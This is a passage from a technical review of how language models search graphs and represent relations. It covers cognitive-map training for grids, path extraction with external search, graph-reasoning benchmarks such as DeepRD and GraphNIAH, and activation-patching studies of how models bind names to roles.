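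The "cognitive map" is a record of a search that the model writes out, beginning at either the start or the goal. For each cell it reaches, the model lists the possible moves and the cells they lead to, until it gets to the other end of the route. Then it traces the route back through this record. In one version it marks moves that hit an obstacle or the edge of the grid as dead ends, and in another it lists all moves without marks.

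The table shows the percentage of test grids solved. In the first setting, the model had to give the shortest route in a single answer. In the second, it moved step by step for up to 200 steps, and after each move the prompt listed the moves it could still make.

| Written before the route | Whole route at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 | 32.1 |
| A trace of the route only | 25–27 | 29–34 |
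| Map from the start, dead ends marked | 58.5 | 85.4 |
| Map from the start, all moves listed | 61.8 | 81.6 |
| Map from the goal, dead ends marked | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Map from the goal, all moves listed | 76.5 | 72.4 |

Maps built from the goal did better in three of the four comparisons. One likely reason is that the final trace then runs from start to goal, so the model can copy its answer in the right order. When the map is built from the start, the trace runs from goal to start, and the model has to reverse it.

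The gains extended well beyond the training range but shrank with distance from it. The training grids reached at most 15 on Kim and colleagues' complexity rating. At a complexity of 25, models with a map still solved more than 40% of grids, while models without one failed soon after the training limit. Part of the 19% for the model without a map may come from small grids, because the test grids ranged up to 20×20 and seem to include sizes it had trained on.

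Prompting alone did not produce such maps. Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and o1 could not apply the method when given up to four worked examples. With examples that showed only the answers, o1, an early model trained to reason at length, solved up to 38% of the problems. The researchers also trained a model to explore by depth-first search. It reached the goal 94.5% of the time, against 88.5% with the best map, but its number of moves grew with the square of the route's length.

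### Letting a program find the path

Another approach uses the language model only to read the text. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani et al., 2024) uses stories that describe relations between people or objects, such as who is whose brother or what lies to the left of what. The task is to infer a relation between two of them that isn't stated directly.

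In one call, the language model turns the story into a graph whose edges represent relations. An ordinary depth-first search then lists every path between the two people or objects in the question. The language model or a logic program works out the answer from each path separately, so if the model misreads a relation, only the paths that contain it are affected.

On StepGame, a test of spatial relations, GPT-4o answered 40.0% of ten-step questions correctly when it reasoned in writing and 48.7% when it received the extracted paths. When the researchers kept the extracted graph but left out the path search, the score fell to 38.8%, so the benefit came from the search. Replacing the final model call with the logic program raised the score to 86.3%. The method can return several answers and counts as correct if any of them matches, which favours it slightly.

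The method helps a newer model much less when that model reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5, released in August 2025, at two levels of reasoning effort. At medium effort, GPT-5 answered 81.4% of the ten-step questions correctly from a plain prompt and 83.7% with extracted paths. At minimal effort, it answered 27.5% from the plain prompt and 68.9% with extracted paths. The external search therefore recovered most of the accuracy that GPT-5 lost when it reasoned less in its own text.

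### Which failures have gone

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning. On the stricter of two measures, the model averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.10 without on graphs of 31 to 50 vertices, and 0.27 and 0.07 on graphs of 51 to 80 vertices.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing, also answer nearly all of the hardest connectivity questions in NLGraph, an older test. These questions use random graphs with at least 26 vertices. In 2023, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered 63% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the prompt. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96%, even though they had to give a complete path and text-davinci-003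 only had to say yes or no. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, solved 75% and 79%.

These graphs are large but easy because each pair of vertices has an edge with a probability of at least 0.3, so the start and the goal are fewer than two steps apart on average. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches, based on the generator that Saparov and colleagues had used for small transformers. Each problem appears both as an edge list and as rules in words.

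On the edge lists, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. The reasoning models handled longer lookaheads, but most of them failed at about 100 to 200, and at shorter ones when there were more branches. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the two-branch problems and none of the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably fail at different lookaheads.

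The drop could occur even if the models use the same method on harder problems. A model that finds the right edge in the list 99% of the time would complete 100 lookups without a mistake in about 37% of cases, and 300 lookups in about 5%. Two other results suggest that lookup causes much of the difficulty. The models also failed on long chains with no branches, but they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the chain's edges in order.

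The researchers read R1's written reasoning for 20 problems on which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them it overlooked an edge in the prompt, in 5 it missed one of the branches at the start, and in only 2 it invented an edge. In another 20 problems, where it gave a wrong path, it invented an edge in 16. Reasoning models thus still invent edges, although much less often than the other models.

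The models also seemed to stop searching early. The reasoning models rarely reached their length limit, and their answers got shorter as the lookahead grew. When the task was to name only the next step of a proof, accuracy settled near one half on problems with two branches and near one quarter on problems with four, the same as guessing.

### With code and without

A model that can run code doesn't have to search the graph itself. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings on 202 graph tasks. The model either reasoned in text, wrote a program after reading the graph in its prompt, or wrote a program that loaded the graph from a file. The table gives the average percentage of fully correct answers.

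| Vertices | Text only | Program, graph in prompt | Program, graph in file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |

The file helps because the model never has to read the graph. When a program needed the graph from the prompt, the models copied it correctly only 54.5% of the time. The remaining decline in the last column comes mainly from programs that ran out of time or memory.

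These averages are low partly because of the tasks and the models. Nearly three quarters of the tasks combine two to four problems, and the set covers much more than path-finding. The models were mostly open ones with 7 to 70 billion weights, along with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 83.5% in text on graphs with ten vertices and 20.2% on graphs with 10,000. With code, the best model solved 97.8% of standard problems on ten-vertex graphs. Wang and colleagues attribute such scores to software libraries that already contain the algorithms, so the scores are weak evidence that a model can search.

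### Searching a long prompt

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026) tests current models on much longer texts. It uses real citations between scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. The prompt lists papers with their references, mixed with unrelated text, up to 200,000 tokens. The model has to say whether a chain of citations connects two papers, choose the connected paper from four candidates, or count all the papers connected to a given one. A chain can run in either direction, but the prompt gives only what each paper cites, so to find out which papers cite a given one, the model has to look for its title in all the other reference lists.

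Each group of connected papers is a tree with at least two long branches at the start of the true path and two more at its end. The groups share no papers. To answer "no", the model has to search the whole group it starts from.

The strongest of the eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 83% to 87% across the three tasks when the path had up to 16 papers and 59% when it had 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at 8 papers to 54% at 32. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models dropped from about 65% at 4 papers to about 40%, and never counted correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash counted correctly in 79% of cases when the group had 100 papers and 25% when it had 250.

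These comparisons used low reasoning effort, so they may understate what the models can do. In a separate test, high effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 38% to 48% with eight times as much output, but it made no reliable difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash or the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

On yes/no questions with paths of 16 papers or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time. Another experiment suggests that they stop searching early. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% and the smallest Qwen3.5 model 72%. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, always incorrect, that none of the candidates was connected. The scores fell to 14% and 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and the models wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

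### One right answer from several methods

Suppose a language model receives the two-branch graph and correctly answers that 2 comes after 1. We can't tell from the answer alone whether it guessed, saw the same puzzle in training, traced the path in its written reasoning, or found the answer in one forward pass.

DeepRD uses new graphs with random vertex names, so models are unlikely to have memorised their layouts. Citations from papers published after training also make memorisation unlikely, but the papers' subjects can still be a clue, because two papers on similar subjects are more likely to belong to the same group. The multiple-choice scores of the two weaker models could partly reflect such clues, since most of their success disappeared when they could answer "none".

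A complete path is much harder to guess than the answer to a yes/no question, but writing it out also gives the model one forward pass per vertex. To test search within a single pass, researchers have to forbid written steps, as Huang and colleagues did when they fine-tuned models to name the next step of a proof immediately. A benchmark that lets each model reason as it likes measures the combined effect of computation within passes and written steps, and two models with equal scores may divide the work between these quite differently.

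When R1 overlooked an edge, its later steps followed consistently from the mistake and led to the wrong conclusion, so its answer probably depended on the reasoning it had written. But these failures occurred at lookaheads of 300 and more. On a graph as small as the two-branch graph, R1 might compute the answer before it writes anything. The researchers could not compare the reasoning and answers of o3 and o3-mini, because OpenAI doesn't release their reasoning text.

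## How pretrained models represent relations stated in a prompt

To find out what a language model does with a graph before it writes anything, researchers have to examine its internal vectors. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did so with almost the smallest graphs that require any inference. Each prompt states two relations among three entities, which makes a chain of three vertices with two labelled edges. The model then answers a question in one word, so it can't write out intermediate steps. The 14 settings fall into four families:

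| Family | Example of the two statements | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | Is Carol's grandmother Alice? |
| Orderings | Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol. | Is Carol younger than Alice? |
| Signed interactions | Gene axs activates bpy. Gene bpy represses chh. | Does axs repress chh? |
| Equivalence | x is equal to y. y is equal to z. | Is z equal to x? |

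The team tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion weights, without worked examples or extra training. Models with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably in most settings, while smaller ones often did not. The large models did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they did not depend on what they had learned about particular names.

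### Recombining internal states

The question comes after the two statements, so the model can use the relations only by reading the statements' internal vectors through attention. Qin and colleagues recorded the vectors for two or more prompts, assembled a new set from parts of them, and ran the model on a question with the new set held fixed. They call this a mosaic experiment. It is a form of activation patching, but each patch usually covers a token position in all layers at once, so the researchers don't have to know which layer matters. They ran each experiment with 50 random sets of names and measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

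The method requires a model that can do the task, because when a model answers poorly, as Llama-3.1-8B did on family trees, its answers to a mosaic are hard to interpret. The detailed results below come from Gemma-3-27B unless another model is named.

### Names and roles

Suppose one prompt describes Alice, Beth and Carol as in the table, and another says that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. The team replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If the model records a relation as a tag on the daughter, Eve's vectors should include the tag "has mother Daisy". If it records names separately from the family structure, Eve should take Beth's place in Beth's family.

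The model answered that Eve's mother was Alice, and gave Daisy almost no more probability than before. It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the unchanged second statement names Beth as Carol's mother. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve.

The answer about Carol implies that the model recorded, independently of the name Beth, that the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second are the same person. If each statement had its own mother and daughter slots, connected only by the shared name, putting Eve in the first statement would have broken the connection. Qin and colleagues describe the resulting representation as three abstract symbols, or roles, joined by two links, with a name attached to each role.

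These roles are more than positions in the text. In one control, the team swapped the positions of the Alice and Beth vectors. In another, it took each vector from a prompt shifted by extra spaces, so that the vector came from the position the other name normally occupies. Neither change had much effect on the answers. The main result held for every model and setting in which the model could do the task.

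### Adding a name to a role

The simplest way to attach a name to a role is to add two vectors:

a(n, r) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(r)

Here a(n, r) is the model's internal state at the token for name n in role r. If the formula holds, the difference between a name's states in two roles is the same for every name. The researchers recorded the state for Daisy at the end of a chain and at the beginning, and subtracted the second from the first. This leaves only the difference between the roles. They then added this difference to Alice's state and subtracted it from Carol's. The model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places, with Carol as the grandmother.

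This worked in most settings, but not for some orderings, such as which places lie east or north of others. Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens held a second copy of the old roles, which the edit didn't change. The equivalence settings can't test the formula, because swapping x and z in "x equals y, y equals z" changes nothing.

### Composing at question time or in advance

A model could store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it, which Qin and colleagues call retrospective composition. It could instead combine them while reading and give each person a location in a common coordinate system, which they call prospective composition. Small networks that merge reachable sets for every vertex also combine much of the information in advance.

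To separate the two, the team changed only the first relation. A simplified coordinate, the generation, shows what each hypothesis predicts. Alice is at 0, a daughter is one higher than her mother, and a mother is one lower than her daughter:

| | Alice | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: Alice has daughter Beth, Beth has daughter Carol | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second prompt: Alice has mother Beth, Beth has daughter Carol | 0 | −1 | 0 |
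| Mosaic, if the model stores locations | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mosaic takes the vectors for the words "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt and everything else from the original. If these vectors hold Carol's location, Carol should now appear in Alice's generation, as Alice's sister. If they hold only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts, Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. The answers generally matched the second prediction across tasks and models.

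The experiment doesn't rule out that the model stored a combined relation at the full stop after "Carol". The model had read both relations by that point, and the full stop kept its vectors from the original prompt, so a combined relation stored there would also have made Carol the granddaughter. This is plausible because the team later found that information about names often spreads to the token after the name.

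Some family-tree cases also deviated. The team swapped the two prompts, so that the original now said that Alice has mother Beth, and the words "has daughter Carol" came from the prompt in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The model's answers about Alice and Carol matched the transplanted version on some questions and the original on another. The model also had trouble confirming that Beth is Carol's mother, which both prompts state.

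Locations would explain this last result, because Beth would be at −1 and Carol at 2, three generations apart, so they could no longer be mother and daughter. If the transplanted words had only carried another copy of the first link, the relation between Beth and Carol should have survived. Llama-3.1-70B also deviated, in one case with the original arrangement of prompts. Plots of its vectors show that they depended on both relations at the second relation word, but mainly on the latest one at "Carol". Both kinds of information therefore seem to be present, and the researchers don't know why a model uses one or the other for a given question.

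### Planting a false relation

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to go from Beth's name to her role, from her role to her mother's role, and from that role to her mother's name. Attention has to match a name in a key and retrieve a role from the value in the first step, then match a role and retrieve a name in the last.

The team tested this by replacing selected keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts with different names, to remove name-specific information. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but it failed with the opposite arrangement. The boundary between earlier and later layers was halfway through the model, except in the Qwen models, where it had to be two thirds of the way through.

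The researchers then gradually removed name information from the remaining keys and values, starting with those that seemed to matter least. Performance began to decline noticeably only when about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still had this information. These were spread over many layers. In other settings with yes-or-no questions, the researchers kept between 0.7% (for neural circuits) and 11.4% (for gene networks). This small set is sufficient but not necessary, because at some stages of the removal the discarded keys and values could also support the answers.

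When the team replaced the selected values at "Alice" with those from "Daisy" in the other prompt, the model wrongly named Daisy as Beth's mother. It still named Beth as Alice's daughter, contradicting its first answer. The edit affects only questions whose answer is Alice's name, because it changes the last step and not the first.

The results differed for yes-or-no questions, which the model can answer by comparing roles without retrieving a name at the end. It still answered them correctly when the researchers removed name information from every value. Replacing Alice's keys with Daisy's made it answer yes to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?". In some orderings, such edits led to unexpected answers, perhaps because unedited keys and values still held the old relation.

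### Two links at most

The study's prompts contain chains of at most two links, always stated in order. No vertex has a second branch, so the model never has to choose between a right and a wrong path. The results therefore show how these models store a small graph but give little evidence of how they would search a larger one. With two links, joining one edge at a time and doubling the known distance are the same operation. The experiments also did not trace the middle step, in which the model gets from one role to another. Longer chains might also change how the model stores the graph, because a model that combines the links only after the question arrives has only the remaining layers and tokens in which to do it.

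### A graph learned from example walks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, found what looks like the opposite arrangement. They assigned unrelated common words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the vertices of a graph and never described the graph. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk over a square or hexagonal grid, or random pairs of neighbours on a ring. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, and four other models gave similar results.

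The researchers averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens and plotted the two directions in which these averages varied most, known as the first two principal components. With enough context, the words formed the grid or ring in the plot. To measure the match, the team used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where A is the adjacency matrix and hᵢ is the average vector of word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model began to improve rapidly at giving probability to valid next words. The amount of context needed for this improvement grew as a power of the grid's size.

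Park and colleagues prove that if vectors minimise this energy while still varying in several directions, their principal components are the graph's slowly varying Laplacian eigenvectors. These are the same kind of coordinates as in *Spectral Journey*, but for vertices instead of edges. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match was close for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95, and weaker for the hexagonal grid, at about 0.75.

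The model's representations kept the words' familiar meanings. When the words were days of the week arranged in a shuffled ring, the first two components still showed the usual weekly order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new ring.

The model's accuracy did not match that of a program that copies neighbours after seeing them once or twice. The model could still be copying after more repetitions, which would also make its accuracy improve slowly at first. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used walks on a 6×6 grid with a condition designed to detect copying, and concluded that copying alone does not explain the predictions.

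Park and colleagues also tested whether the geometry affects the output. They moved the current word to another place in the graph by changing its first two components, then checked whether the most likely next word was a neighbour of the new place. This happened in 61% of cases on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figures to 77% and 68%. The geometry therefore influences the predicted next word but accounts for only part of the model's behaviour.

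### Do the two findings conflict?

Qin and colleagues conclude that models mainly store separate links, while Park and colleagues find a layout of the whole graph. In Park and colleagues' study, the model reads a long walk that repeats each link many times, and it only has to name a neighbour. In Qin and colleagues' study, it reads two sentences that state each link once, and the question may require joining them. A layout can also arise from links alone. If each word's vector takes in some information about its neighbours, the vectors of neighbouring words become similar and the graph's shape appears in a plot, even if the model never assigns any word a location.

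*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models make little use of the layout beyond predicting the next step. The study reproduced the layout in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models continued a walk well when it was in their own unfinished answer. They did much worse when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the answer, although the layout was just as clear.

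In a second task, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". They reached only about 40% on 4×4 grids. When the prompt listed the coordinates of each word instead, some exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule itself. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids. With listed coordinates, the two Gemini models tested were nearly perfect.

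This study and that of Qin and colleagues both tested Gemma-3-27B. The model could combine relations stated in a prompt but made poor use of a layout it had inferred from a walk, so the findings are compatible. The deviating family-tree answers suggest that one model can represent links and locations at the same time. Because the evidence for links comes from stated relations and the evidence for a layout comes from walks, a direct comparison would apply the mosaic method to a walk, with a question about two words two steps apart.
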